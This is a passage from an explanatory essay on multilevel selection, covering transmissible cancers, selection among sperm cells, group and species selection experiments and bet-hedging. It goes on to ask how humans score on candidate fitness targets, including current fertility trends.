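A few cancers have escaped this limit by spreading as living cells from one animal to another. One passes between dogs during mating and began in a single dog about 11,000 years ago, according to *Mitochondrial genetic diversity, selection and recombination in a canine transmissible cancer* (2016). *Between the Devil and the Deep Blue Sea*, a review from 2021, gives a range of 4,000 to 8,500 years. The tumours usually shrink after three to nine months, and the cancer has little effect on dog numbers. It has reached at least 90 countries, according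 to *A Sixth Modality of Infectious Disease*. The cancer cells have also taken in mitochondria, which supply a cell's energy, from their hosts at least five times.

If success is measured by gene copies, the dog in which this cancer began may be one of the most successful dogs that ever lived. But its genes have spread in tumours, and most of what selection built into the dog, such as its legs and sense of smell, contributes nothing to the tumour cells' success.

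Tasmanian devils have two transmissible cancers, which they spread by biting one another's faces. In *The evolution of two transmissible cancers in Tasmanian devils*, Stammnitz, Gori and colleagues (2023) compared the genomes of 78 tumours of the first cancer and 41 of the second. They estimate that the first arose in 1986 (likely range 1982 to 1989), ten years before anyone noticed it, and that the second arose in about 2011. Researchers discovered the second in 2014. Most tumours of the first cancer gain about 200 single-letter mutations a year, and the second cancer gains them three times as fast. The first cancer evades the immune system by turning down the genes for molecules that would reveal its cells as foreign.

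Both cancers are usually fatal. The first has spread through almost the whole species, which conservationists listed as endangered in 2008. *No evidence that a transmissible cancer has shifted from emergence to endemism* reports that the population's decline has since slowed, and that recent models predict the devils will survive in low numbers. Like gene A, which spread while shrinking its own population, this cancer is multiplying in a shrinking population of hosts. Transmissible cancers seem to be rare, though biologists have also found them in shellfish, including a clam cancer that is more than 200 years old.

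Selection among the stem cells that produce sperm is more common, and more important for evolution because children can inherit its results. These cells divide throughout a man's adult life, and a mutation that helps one of them multiply, called a driver mutation, ends up in more of his sperm. Neville and colleagues sequenced 81 semen samples from men aged 24 to 75 and found 40 genes in which selection favoured mutations. They estimate that 0.5 per cent of sperm carry a known driver mutation at age 30, and 2.6 per cent at 70. *Mutation timing, accumulation, and selection in the male germline shape inheritance risk* (2026), which examined fathers of affected children, reports similar figures, 0.35 per cent at 30 and 2.0 per cent at 60.

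Many of these mutations are harmful to a child who inherits them. Most of the 40 genes are linked to developmental disorders or a higher risk of cancer. Neville and colleagues find mutations that probably cause disease, including ones that are not known drivers, in about 2 per cent of sperm from men aged 30 and 4.5 per cent from men aged 70, nearly three times what mutation alone would produce.

Selection among cells affects which mutations people inherit, but selection among people then removes most of the damaging ones. Of 31 genes in which damaging mutations were unusually common in sperm, 27 had fewer such mutations than expected in the general population. The other four had more than expected, which Neville and colleagues attribute to a steady supply from the testes that selection among people is too weak to remove.

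### Why bodies mostly work as wholes

In *Williams Rule and Its Relevance for Positive Change Efforts*, the biologist David Sloan Wilson gives the general rule that adaptation at any level requires selection at that level, and that selection at lower levels tends to undermine it. Several features of reproduction explain why a body is generally a well-designed whole, even though one might expect selection among its trillions of cells, each with thousands of genes, to undermine that design.

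Meiosis is usually fair, meaning that every gene has the same chance of entering each sperm or egg. When it is, a gene can leave more copies only by helping its carrier, or its carrier's relatives, leave more offspring. Genes for sharper eyes and genes for a stronger heart both spread this way.

Most animals also begin life as a single cell. The body's cells are copies of the fertilised egg, so apart from new mutations their relatedness is 1, and Hamilton's rule reduces to b > c. A liver cell leaves no descendants after the body dies, but the sperm or eggs it helps to produce carry the same genes.

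Starting from one cell also helps selection among bodies remove mutations that benefit a cell at the body's expense. Suppose 1 per cent of a parent's cells carry a mutation that makes them divide faster but weakens the body. If each offspring grew from a clump of 100 cells, it would start with one fast cell on average, and the fast cells' share could rise in every generation. If each grows from one cell, 99 offspring in 100 lack the mutation, and the remaining one has it in every cell and suffers its full effect. For the same reason, selection among people can remove mutations that spread in the testes. The devils' tumours have no single-cell stage. Stammnitz and colleagues found one tumour with two distinct cell lineages, in proportions of about 60 to 40, which had probably passed from devil to devil together.

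The rest of the genome can also suppress a gene that spreads at the body's expense. The biologist Egbert Leigh called this the "parliament of genes". He argued that such a gene harms most of the body's other genes, because they depend on the body's offspring to be passed on. A mutation in any of them that silences the harmful gene will therefore tend to spread, and such a mutation could occur at many places in the genome.

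Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, turned this into a model. A distorter gene changes some trait of its carriers in a way that gets it into a share (1 + t)/2 of their offspring, but reduces the number of offspring by a fraction c. It spreads when

c < t(1 − c)

A suppressor gene that reduces its carriers' offspring by a fraction s spreads when s < c. Suppose t is 0.5, c is 0.2 and s is 0.05. The distorter spreads, because 0.2 is less than 0.4. The suppressor then spreads, and the distorter loses its advantage and disappears. If c were only 0.03, the suppressor would not spread, but the distorter would reduce its carriers' offspring by just 3 per cent. The lasting harm is therefore no greater than the loss of offspring caused by suppression, which Scott and West argue is usually small. Selection also tends to make distorters stronger until it favours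 suppressing them.

Suppressors take time to arise, so Scott and West also estimated how much distortion there would be on average as new distorters keep appearing. If distorters and suppressors arise at the same rate per gene, the average distortion is approximately

kθ ÷ (1 − θ)

where k is the strength of an unsuppressed distorter and θ is the fraction of genes that would gain from the distortion. In women, about 4 per cent of genes would gain from having more daughters than sons, so the average distortion would be about 4 per cent of its full strength. The size of the genome makes no difference, because a larger genome produces more distorters and more suppressors in the same proportion.

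In the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans*, a gene on the X chromosome called *Dox* can disrupt sperm that carry a Y. When it does, more than 80 per cent of a male's offspring are daughters. Biologists rarely see this because another gene, *Nmy*, which originated as a copy of *Dox*, silences it. Crosses between fly species sometimes separate a gene like *Dox* from its suppressor and reveal a hidden bias.

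Scott and West's model bears on human motives because one version of it concerns helping. Some genes are active only when they come from the mother. Relatedness to a half-sister on the mother's side is one half for such a gene and zero for a gene from the father, so the organism's relatedness to her is the average, one quarter. If giving up one offspring would let the half-sister raise three more, rb is 1.5 for the mother's gene and 0.75 for the organism. Selection on the mother's gene therefore favours the sacrifice, because 1.5 is more than the one offspring given up, even though the sacrifice would lower the organism's inclusive fitness. In the model, such distortions end up either small or suppressed.

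Scott and West's model leaves out transposable elements and most meiotic drivers, including those like the t-haplotype, because they can spread at the body's expense without changing the organism's traits. Suppressors of the t-haplotype seem to be rare in wild mice, although the haplotype is probably 1.5 to 2 million years old. Manser and colleagues suggest that suppressors may have become unnecessary because females mate with several males. *Ancient gene drives* also describes drivers that have apparently lasted for hundreds of thousands of years without taking over or disappearing. Presgraves and colleagues argue that drive has shaped many features of genomes, and that biologists easily overlook it when a driver is weak, suppressed or already universal. Such conflicts can leave extensive traces in DNA without noticeably changing how an animal sees, feeds or cares for its young.

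### What selection inside bodies can build

The brain depends on many genes and cells working together, and most of those genes are passed on in the same way. A mutation that improves the brain generally spreads because people who carry it, or their relatives, have more surviving children. Selection among genes and cells inside a body mostly favours simpler traits, such as disabling sperm that carry a rival gene or dividing faster. It can also affect the brain by damaging what selection among organisms produced, as when a mutation that spread in a father's testes causes a developmental disorder in his child.

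Inclusive fitness is therefore a good summary of what selection favoured in human motives. Choosing it over the success of single genes or cells is not arbitrary, but the choice depends on facts that could have been different. If most human genes were drivers, or if children grew from clumps of their parents' cells, selection among organisms might never have produced anything as coordinated as a brain. Inclusive fitness would then describe human bodies poorly, even though some genes would still spread at the expense of others.

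## Selection among groups, species and lineages

A body is a group of cells and a herd is a group of bodies, so selection could in principle work on herds as it works on bodies. In 1972 Price extended his equation to populations that live in groups. For groups of equal size, it becomes

change in average trait = (covariance between groups + average covariance within groups) ÷ average fitness

The first covariance compares whole groups and is positive if groups with more of the trait leave more offspring per member. The second compares members of the same group.

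Suppose there are two groups of 100 asexual animals, with 80 altruists in the first and 20 in the second. An animal that neither helps nor receives help leaves 1 offspring. Each altruist gives up 0.5 offspring and adds 0.02 offspring to every member of its group, including itself, for a total of 2 added offspring.

| | First group | Second group | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruists at the start | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 100 of 200 |
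| Offspring per altruist | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.86 |
| Offspring per non-altruist | 2.6 | 1.4 | 1.64 |
| Altruists in the next generation | 168 of 220 | 18 of 130 | 186 of 350 |
| Change in altruists' share | 80% to 76.4% | 20% to 13.8% | 50% to 53.1% |

The altruists' share falls in both groups but rises overall, because most of them live in the group that grows faster. In the equation, the covariance between groups is 0.135, the covariance within each group is −0.08, and average fitness is 1.75. The altruists' share therefore rises by (0.135 − 0.08) ÷ 1.75, or about 0.031.

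This gain does not last if the groups stay apart. Under the same rules, the altruists' overall share peaks at 58 per cent after three generations, is below half by the sixth, and then falls towards zero. By that time nearly everyone descends from the first group, where the altruists' share is shrinking. Altruism persists only if something keeps bringing altruists together, for example if groups regularly break up and a few relatives found each new one.

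### The same numbers as kin selection

Hamilton's rule gives the same result. The average altruist lives in a group where 68 per cent of the animals are altruists, and the average non-altruist in one where 32 per cent are. The difference, 0.36, is the relatedness r between an animal and its group in the statistical sense. Since b is 2 and c is 0.5, rb is 0.72, which is greater than c by 0.22. This equals the gap between the 1.86 offspring of the average altruist and the 1.64 of the average non-altruist. The altruists only have to live with other altruists more often than they would by chance. Family ties are an obvious way for that to happen, but the altruists don't have to be siblings or cousins.

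Krupp derives both the two-level equation and Hamilton's rule from Price's original equation, so they always give the same result for whether a trait spreads. Some biologists call kin selection a special case of group selection, and others think group selection is an unhelpful name for kin selection. Both descriptions work as ways of accounting for a trait's spread. Finding that groups of altruists outgrow other groups therefore doesn't refute the claim that selection favours inclusive fitness, because the altruists in the table also have higher inclusive fitness.

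The remaining dispute is about causes. Suppose a trait lets its bearer leave 2 offspring instead of 1 and affects no other animal. If 80 of the 100 animals in one group have the trait and 20 of the 100 in another do, 36 per cent of the trait's increase in frequency appears in the Price equation as selection between groups, even though living in a group doesn't affect how many offspring any animal leaves.

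Field biologists often use another method, contextual analysis, which separately estimates the effects of an animal's own trait and its group's average. It correctly finds no group effect in this example, but it can fail elsewhere. Krupp describes the philosopher Samir Okasha's case of meiotic drive, in which every organism leaves the same number of offspring. The driving allele does better beside a rival than beside a copy of itself, so contextual analysis wrongly finds selection among organisms.

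Krupp's solution is to find out what a trait affects directly. Some sailors may thrive on a voyage while others die, but a shipwreck affects everyone aboard. By this test, the altruists in the table are a case of selection among individuals if each one feeds particular neighbours, and of selection among groups if their efforts determine whether the whole group survives the winter. The numbers of offspring could be the same either way, so biologists also need to know how the animals live.

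### Beetles, hens and quail

An experimenter can create selection between groups by choosing which groups breed. Wade (1976), in *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium*, did this with flour beetles. Every 37 days, Wade started new populations from the largest existing ones in one treatment and from the smallest in another. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* reports that after nine rounds, the populations selected for large size averaged 178 beetles and those selected for small size averaged 20.

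Wade also kept control populations with selection only among individuals, and their average size fell from over 200 adults to about 50 in five rounds. Choosing the largest populations therefore mostly prevented a decline that selection among individuals would have caused. Flour beetles eat eggs and larvae, which feeds the cannibal and shrinks the population. This work is the source of Yudkowsky's example of insects that were selected for small populations and responded by eating the young.

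Hens that share a cage have a similar conflict of interest, because they peck one another, sometimes to death. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes a breeding programme that began in 1982 with White Leghorns. Muir housed each father's offspring together in one cage, then selected or rejected the whole group for breeding.

| | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
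| Hens that died within the year | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived in the year | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per 100 living hens per day | 52 | 68 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |
| Mass of eggs per hen housed | 5.1 kg | 13.4 kg |

Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation. Eggs per hen rose 2.6-fold because the hens lived about twice as long and laid about 30 per cent more often. By the sixth generation, selected hens in shared cages died no more often than unselected hens in single cages, of which 9.1 per cent died. Muir kept the unselected hens only in single cages, so this comparison can't show how they would have done in shared ones. But *MULTILEVEL SELECTION WITH KIN AND NON-KIN GROUPS, EXPERIMENTAL RESULTS WITH JAPANESE QUAIL* (Muir, Bijma and Schinckel, 2013) describes a direct comparison from the same starting stock, in which choosing the best individual hens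 made survival worse.

The hens in each cage had the same father, so Muir was selecting families as well as groups. The quail experiment shows how much this matters. Muir and colleagues bred quail for their weight at 43 days, keeping them in cages of 16. All the birds in a cage had the same father in one line, while no two did in the other. They chose the parents of the next generation by the same statistical method in both lines, and recorded a weight of zero for birds that died early, usually from pecking or fighting.

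Over 17 overlapping rounds of selection, weight rose by 1.30 grams per round in the family cages but only 0.13 grams in the mixed ones. Mortality was 6.6 per cent in the family cages and 8.5 per cent in the mixed ones. When relatives share a cage, a gene for gentleness makes its carrier's cage-mates heavier, and they are likely to carry the gene too. In a mixed cage, most of the benefit goes to birds without the gene. The grouping therefore worked largely because the groups were families, as Hamilton's rule would suggest.

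Marín, Clark and colleagues, in *Abundant empirical evidence of multilevel selection revealed by a bibliometric review*, found 280 studies that support selection at more than one level, 180 in the laboratory and 100 in the field. To count as support, a study only had to measure selection explicitly at different levels, even if selection among individuals turned out to be stronger. In 25 studies that used contextual analysis, selection was about as strong among groups as among individuals, though this method can make a gene-level effect look like a group-level one. Marín and colleagues also acknowledge that journals tend to publish positive results.

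These studies show that selection among groups can happen. They are weaker evidence of how often it has shaped organisms in nature, because an experimenter can control which animals live together and prevent them from moving. Migration makes groups more alike. In a standard model of many equal groups of asexual animals, the relatedness within a group settles at about 1 ÷ (1 + 2M), where M is the number of migrants that arrive in each generation. Relatedness is a third with one migrant and about 0.05 with ten. With ten, an act of help would have to benefit others about 21 times as much as it harms the helper for selection to favour it. The benefit must be larger still if the neighbours who receive it then compete with the helper's relatives for food and space.

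### Species that keep a costly trait

Species exchange few genes, so migration does much less to erase the differences between them. The best-known evidence for selection among species comes from the nightshade family, which includes potatoes and tomatoes. Many of its species are self-incompatible, meaning that a plant rejects its own pollen and needs pollen from another plant.

Within such a species, a mutant that accepts its own pollen has two advantages. It can set seed when no partner is near, and it passes on two sets of its genes through each seed it fertilises itself, while its pollen can still fertilise other plants. Self-incompatibility is therefore lost repeatedly and hardly ever evolves back. Yet many species still have it, when we would expect nearly all to have lost it by now.

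*Species selection maintains self-incompatibility* (Goldberg and colleagues, 2010) explained this by estimating from the family tree of living nightshades how fast self-fertile and self-incompatible species split and die out. Self-fertile species split faster but died out faster still, so self-incompatible species multiplied more quickly overall. Self-fertilisation may help an individual plant but leave its descendants with less of the genetic variety they need to cope with change.

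A simple model shows how the two kinds of selection can balance. Let q be the rate at which self-incompatible species lose the trait, and let d be their advantage in net growth, that is, in splitting minus dying out. The share of species that keep the trait settles at

1 − q ÷ d

Suppose species lose self-incompatibility at a rate q of 0.2 per million years, and the net diversification rate (speciation minus extinction) of self-incompatible species is higher than that of self-compatible ones by d, which is 0.4 per million years. Half of the species are then self-incompatible at any time, even though every one of them may eventually lose the trait. If d were smaller than q, the trait would vanish.

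This is the kind of species-level defence that Cannell proposed against gene A, which spreads within a species while harming it. But the statistical evidence is less secure than the logic. Extinct species are mostly missing from such family trees, so researchers infer extinction rates from how the surviving species branch. Goldberg and Daniel Rabosky showed in 2015 that this type of method often finds a link between a trait and the splitting of species where there is none.

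Evidence about selection among species is also scarce, and only two of the 280 studies that Marín and colleagues collected examined it. *Are All Species Created Equal?* argues against the view that all species are about equally fit, reviewing evidence that abundant, widespread species tend to last longer than rare species with small ranges. Selection among species requires such differences, but they must also be inherited, and a species can be widespread for reasons that it will not pass on to its daughter species.

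### Good years and bad years

Self-fertilisation is advantageous for a while but may be disastrous later, so whether it is successful depends on when one counts the descendants. Timing can also matter without any groups or species. Suppose type A leaves 1.1 offspring per parent every year, and type B leaves 2 in good years and 0.5 in bad years, which are equally common. All the parents die each year. B has the higher yearly average, 1.25 against 1.1. But after ten good years and ten bad ones, in any order, A has grown 6.7-fold and B is back to its original size, because ten doublings and ten halvings cancel out.

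Yearly growth factors multiply, so the relevant average over time is the geometric mean, the constant yearly factor that would give the same total growth. It is 1.1 for A and √(2 × 0.5) = 1 for B. Averaged over all possible 20-year sequences, B grows by a factor of 1.25<sup>20</sup>, or about 87, but that average comes mostly from a few sequences with unusually many good years. B finishes ahead of A in only about a quarter of 20-year sequences and about a tenth of 100-year ones.

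This result requires all the B parents to have good and bad years together. If many of them lived in separate valleys with unrelated weather, about half would leave 2 offspring each year and the other half 0.5. Type B would then grow by a factor of about 1.25 a year and overtake A. So even A's advantage depends on how the B organisms are spread out, which is not a property of any one of them.

Plants in dry places can reduce the risk by leaving some seeds dormant, a strategy called bet-hedging. Smith and colleagues use it to compare measures of fitness. Suppose a seed that germinates leaves 10 new seeds in a good year and none in a bad one, dormant seeds always survive, and good and bad years are equally common. If all the seeds germinate, the average yearly growth factor is 5, the highest possible, but the plant dies out in the first bad year. The geometric mean is highest when 44 per cent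 germinate. The plant's numbers then grow 5-fold in a good year and fall to 56 per cent in a bad one, giving a geometric mean of about 1.67.

If each plant leaves 100 seeds instead of 10, the best fraction to germinate rises to 49.5 per cent. Masel, Smith and colleagues, in *Q&A*, cite the classic result that the fraction of seeds that germinate should evolve to equal the probability of a wet year. The best fraction in this example gets closer to that probability as the yield increases.

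Even the geometric mean leaves out the risk that a new type dies out by chance while it is still rare. Smith and colleagues modelled the evolution of a seed bank twice, judging each new strategy once by its growth rate when rare and once by its probability of taking over the population. The second measure led to a lower germination rate. Germinating more seeds makes a type's numbers fluctuate more, which makes the type more likely to die out.

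Neither measure helps much when two types coexist, as hawks and doves do, because neither type is likely to take over. For such cases, Smith and colleagues propose treating each type in turn as a newcomer among the other, adding up its numbers from its first appearance until it dies out by chance, and comparing the two totals. Each total reflects how long a type lasts as well as how common it becomes. This is a little like Grace's idea of selection for existence, but it compares rivals in a single population.

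### The lineage as the bearer of fitness

An annual plant lives through only one year, so we can't tell from its own offspring how well its strategy copes with both good and bad years. Masel and colleagues therefore attribute long-term fitness to a genetic lineage, the line of gene copies that descends from one mutation. A lineage is physical, because each copy comes from an earlier one, whereas an allele is a piece of information. If the same mutation occurs twice, it starts two lineages of the same allele. A lineage can also pass from one species to another, as when bacteria exchange genes.

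Genes that affect the mutation rate are a good reason to look at lineages. Such a gene may not change how many offspring its carrier has, but more mutations mean more harmful changes, and occasionally more useful ones, in later generations. Counting one generation of offspring would miss this effect. In 1973 Ilan Eshel proposed judging these genes by the probability that a line of descendants survives in the long run.

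Akçay and Van Cleve (2016), in *There is no fitness but fitness, and the lineage is its bearer*, apply the idea to social behaviour. They argue that inclusive fitness is ordinary Darwinian fitness averaged over the social, environmental and demographic circumstances that the members of a gene lineage encounter. Suppose the altruists in the two groups all belong to one lineage. Four fifths of them live in the first group and leave 2.1 offspring each, while one fifth live in the second and leave 0.9. The lineage's average is 0.8 × 2.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 1.86, compared with 0.2 × 2.6 + 0.8 × 1.4 = 1.64 for the non-altruists. The difference is again 0.22, the same as rb − c.

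According to Masel and colleagues, mathematical models confirm that the two calculations can yield exactly the same expression, and preconceptions influence which one people choose. Masel and colleagues prefer to analyse lineages because the same method then covers bet-hedging, mutation rates and altruism. The fate of a gene that changes the mutation rate depends on its carriers' children and grandchildren, and the fate of a gene for helping also depends on siblings and cousins who are alive at the same time.

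This is a good reason for a theorist to use lineages, but doing so gives up the main practical use of inclusive fitness, which is to predict what an individual such as a worker ant will do. A lineage has no behavior of its own, and its members may live thousands of years apart. Lehmann and Rousset's maximum was likewise a property of an allele rather than of any one animal, unless selection was weak.

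A lineage's success also depends on when it is measured, and no date is the uniquely correct one. In Yudkowsky's example, a gene for copying DNA perfectly succeeds while the climate is stable and fails in the next ice age. Type B is ahead after one good year but usually behind after twenty. Masel and colleagues note that some lineages, such as those behind the core machinery cells use to make proteins, now include all cellular life. Over the longest timescale these lineages are the most successful, but humans share them with every bacterium, so their success is no reason to single out the human species.

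Selection needs no such date because it works without foresight, and a long-run measure only predicts the accumulated result. Saying that evolution "favoured" the cautious seeds therefore summarises many separate years, and in some of them the reckless seeds did better.

### A population of one

Only one biosphere is known, which is a problem for the view that evolution's target is the spread of life. In a population with a single member, the covariance term in the Price equation is zero, so any change in the biosphere falls under the transmission term. Selection may still act among the organisms inside the biosphere, but that is not selection among biospheres.

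The biochemist Ford Doolittle, who co-wrote one of the 1980 papers on selfish DNA, raised this objection to the Gaia hypothesis in 1981 and later looked for a way around it. In *Natural Selection Through Survival Alone, and the Possibility of Gaia* (2014), he argued that survival alone can amount to a kind of selection, because things that last longer have more time to acquire further features that help them last.

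Suppose there are 1,000 planets with life. In each billion years, a biosphere without a certain kind of stabilising cycle has a 10 per cent chance of acquiring one. Then half of the biospheres still without a cycle die out, as do a tenth of those with one. After four billion years about 164 biospheres are left, and three quarters of them have the cycle. If the cycle made no difference to survival, only 34 per cent would have it. So Doolittle is right that survival alone can make a stabilising feature common.

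However, none of those biospheres could pass its cycle on to another. A second useful feature would have to arise separately in each one, which makes this a poor way to build anything complicated.

The example also needs many planets. On Earth, people can observe only that life has lasted, which is weak evidence for the same reason that human survival is in Cannell's argument. Cannell's remedy was to look for the ruins of other cases, but that isn't possible here until someone finds life elsewhere.

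In *Darwinizing Gaia* (2017), Doolittle tried a different approach that does not require other planets. He proposed treating the great chemical cycles as the units of selection, rather than the species that carry them out. Nitrogen, for example, passes from the air into living things and back again in a series of steps, each of which can be performed by different microbes at different times. Doolittle compares the cycle to a song that can last for centuries while its singers, the microbes, come and go.

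The Earth has many such cycles, so one can at least compare those that last with those that don't. An obvious objection is that microbes perform each step because they get energy or nutrients from it, and the cycle is an unplanned result. Doolittle accepts that biologists would have to stretch the idea of natural selection to include differences in persistence, and Bourrat's use of the Price equation suggests that they can do so consistently. Even then, this process would favour the persistence of cycles, and a cycle could last through a catastrophe that destroyed most species if a few microbes survived to carry out its steps. Its success would therefore be a strange measure of the success of life, let alone of humans.

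### Selection at a level and adaptation at a level

The biologist George Williams pointed out in 1966, in a passage that Krupp quotes, that a group can benefit just because its members' adaptations add up. A herd of fast deer loses few members to wolves, but each deer runs to save itself. There would be good evidence that selection had adapted herds as such only if the deer were organised as a herd, for example if some kept watch while others fed and they took turns according to what the herd needed.

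Selection can act on groups or species without giving them any adaptations of their own. Self-incompatibility is an example. Plants that avoid fertilising themselves often have healthier seedlings, which is enough to explain how selection among plants could have built the machinery for recognising pollen. Selection among species helps explain why the machinery is still common, but it did not build any part of it. Muir's gentle hens are a less clear case. Selection among cages made them gentle by changing how each hen behaves, without giving the group in each cage any new organisation.

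Groups can have real adaptations, most obviously in ant and bee colonies, which divide work among members that mostly do not breed. A worker's genes reach the next generation largely through the success of the colony, as a liver cell's do through the success of the body. Krupp describes the workers as all being on the same ship. Members of human groups, by contrast, have children of their own, move between groups and may prosper while their neighbours do badly.

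Speed matters too, because a complicated adaptation requires many improvements, one after another. Suppose 1 per cent of species have a trait that lets them leave twice as many daughter species as others every million years, which is roughly how long a mammal species lasts. The trait takes about seven million years to spread to a majority of species. An allele that raises an individual's fitness by only 1 per cent takes about 460 generations to rise from a share of 1 per cent to a majority, or 11,500 years if a generation lasts 25 years. Selection among species is a hundred times stronger here, but it still takes about 600 times as long.

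The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated roughly seven million years ago. Since then, selection among individuals has had some 280,000 generations to modify the brain, while selection among species has had time for only a few rounds. Selection among species could help explain why one large-brained ape survived when its close relatives died out, but it is far too slow to have built the brain or the particular desires that go with it.

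## How humans score on each candidate target

Selection among species did little to build the human brain, but we can still ask how well humans have done as a species, or by any other proposed standard. The answer depends partly on what we count. *Pelagibacter*, a tiny ocean bacterium with very few genes, ranks first by number of organisms, with about 10<sup>28</sup> living cells. Trees rank first by mass because they compete with one another for height. Algae and grasses rank first by energy flow because only a small fraction of the energy reaches each higher step in the food chain. Humans rank first only on measures such as the amount of energy a species controls, including the energy in its engines and power stations.

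| Target | How humans score so far | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A gene's share of the human population | No score for the species, because the shares always add up to 100 per cent | Scoring individuals |
| Inclusive fitness | About two surviving children per woman, which keeps a population steady | Comparing this with what people could achieve |
| Inherited desires | High, since people still seek food, sex, children and respect | Asking whether the desires still have their old effects |
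| Number of organisms | 8.3 billion, far more than any other ape | Comparing humans with bacteria |
| Mass | 0.01 per cent of living matter, about level with cattle | Comparing humans with groups of species, such as trees |
| Energy | More than any other animal, less than plants | The meaning of "control" |
| Spread of life | Negative, since plant mass has roughly halved | Counting only mammals, or counting the future |
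| Persistence | About 300,000 years, which is short for a mammal species | The future |

### Numbers, mass and energy

Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), in *The biomass distribution on Earth*, estimate that living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon. Plants have about 450 billion of this, bacteria 70 billion, animals 2 billion and humans 0.06 billion. About 70 per cent of plant mass is stems and trunks, mostly wood with little metabolic activity, but plants' roots and leaves alone still far outweigh any other group.

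Trees, however, are a large group of species, and humans do well compared with other single species. Humans together weigh about as much as all cattle or all Antarctic krill, and more than eight times as much as all wild mammals combined. A commenter on *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* proposed body mass as the measure of success and put only cattle ahead of humans. Cattle are numerous because people breed them for food, so a species can score very highly for reasons other than its own desires.

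How humans compare with the bacterium *Pelagibacter* depends greatly on whether we measure mass or count individuals. Its 10<sup>28</sup> cells would contain as much carbon as all humans if each held about 6 femtograms (a femtogram is a millionth of a billionth of a gram), which is about right for such a small bacterium. The two are therefore roughly equal by mass, but the bacterium outnumbers humans by a billion billion to one.

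The evidence also supports the claim about energy flow. Bar-On and colleagues estimate that algae and other producers in the sea contain only about 1 billion tonnes of carbon, yet these produce roughly as much new growth as all the plants on land because they replace themselves within days. However, this measure counts the same energy several times as it passes from grass to antelope to lion.

Humans do best on measures that include their machines. *Human biomass movement exceeds the biomass movement of all land animals combined* (Rosenberg, Wiedenhofer and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the mass of each kind of animal by the distance it travels. Humans score over 40 times as much as all wild land mammals, birds and arthropods (insects and their relatives) combined. Sea animals score about seven times as much as humans, even though fishing and whaling have cut their total by more than half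 since 1850.

Human transport uses about 30,000 terawatt-hours of energy a year, some 300 times what land vertebrates use to move. All human energy use averages roughly 20 terawatts. But plants and algae store energy in new growth at a rate of more than 100 terawatts, so humans rank first only if the sunlight a plant captures doesn't count as energy it controls. People can burn a forest for fuel, which is a reasonable sense of "control", but no plant or bacterium could control energy in that way. Choosing this measure because humans rank first on it would also be picking the target after seeing the result, which TekhneMakre warned against.

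### Humans and other apes

Cannell gives humans a score of more than 10,000 relative to a typical species of great ape. No other living species of great ape has more than a few hundred thousand members. There are about 28,000 humans for every western gorilla if the gorillas number 300,000, and about 400,000 for every bonobo if there are 20,000 bonobos. Cannell's figure is therefore correct, and even conservative, for living apes.

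Other apes are scarce partly because humans have hunted them and cleared their forests. If a typical species would have had a million members without humans, the human score would be 8,300, slightly below Cannell's figure. Cannell also defines a score of 1 as the expected result of drawing a great ape species. Humans are one of the eight living great ape species, and including them raises the average population to just over a billion and lowers the human score to 8.

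A comparison with the past avoids both problems. *Circling the drain*, a review of the extinction crisis, puts the human population 11,000 years ago at about 4 million, so it has grown about 2,000-fold since then. Humans have done well on all of these comparisons, which supports Cannell's view that the exact scale doesn't matter if the target is the size of the species.

Cannell adds that humans are on course to be the most successful species ever "if current trends continue". But humans could never be as numerous as the bacterium *Pelagibacter*, and births are now trending downward.

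### What people do when they could have more children

The UN Population Division's latest estimates, from 2024, put world fertility in 2026 at 2.23 births per woman, according to Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time*. The figure was 3.3 in 1990, as IISD's *Global population to peak this century* notes, and 4.9 in the 1950s. The United Nations (2024) expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

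Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think this is too high. In an August 2026 paper, they use newer birth records from countries such as Egypt, Mexico and the Philippines to put world fertility at no more than 2.19. They estimate that a steady population needs 2.20, rather than the usual 2.1, because death rates and the ratio of boys to girls vary between countries. They acknowledge that the gap between 2.19 and 2.20 is within the margin of error. If they are right about the trend, the population will peak at around 9 billion in about 2056.

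La Nouvelle Tribune's *Fécondité mondiale* (2026) reports UN estimates that 136 countries and territories are now below the replacement rate of 2.1 births per woman, compared with four in 1950. South Korea's rate is 0.76, while sub-Saharan Africa's is still near four. At South Korea's rate, 100 people would have about 36 children and 13 grandchildren between them.

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that births have lately dropped most in poor and middle-income countries, and among women with less money and schooling. In 2025, fertility was 0.87 children per woman in Thailand and 1.01 in Colombia. This pattern is hard to explain by wealth, the explanation suggested by the dog owners in *Have we really forsaken natural selection* who could afford fifty children. In the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026), Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick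 conjecture that modern life makes a third child expensive and childlessness cheap.

Because children come in whole numbers, small changes in these two decisions have a large effect. Suppose that out of 100 women, 10 have no children, 15 have one, 40 have two and 35 have three, for an average of 2. If 20 of the women with three had stopped at two, and 10 of the women with two had remained childless, the average would be 1.6.

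This explanation is about costs, so it doesn't show that people have stopped wanting children. A couple may want a third child but be unable to afford a bigger home. Someone who cared only about inclusive fitness would have the child and put up with the smaller home. South Korea has spent about 270 billion dollars over sixteen years to encourage births, without halting the decline. People evidently weigh children against other things and often choose the other things.

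Sperm donation is a cleaner test, because a donor doesn't have to house or bring up the child. TekhneMakre observes in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* that few men are very interested in it. Childlessness is a less clean test, because the figures combine people who chose to have no children with people who could not have them or never found a partner. Contraception is better evidence of choice. Cannell notes that forms of condom are at least 5,000 years old, so people were avoiding some pregnancies while the human population grew enormously.

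Some people plan for descendants. TekhneMakre names Genghis Khan as the best-known candidate, alongside prolific sperm donors and mothers of a dozen children. The mothers are the most convincing case, because they give up a lot for each child. Conquest brought Genghis Khan power and wealth as well as offspring, so his many descendants are weak evidence of what he wanted. Cannell, who was expecting a child when writing, had planned it "for reasons I cannot fully yet articulate". That sounds like the common desire for a child rather than a desire for inclusive fitness, which one or two children would not satisfy.

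### Could selection raise birth rates again?

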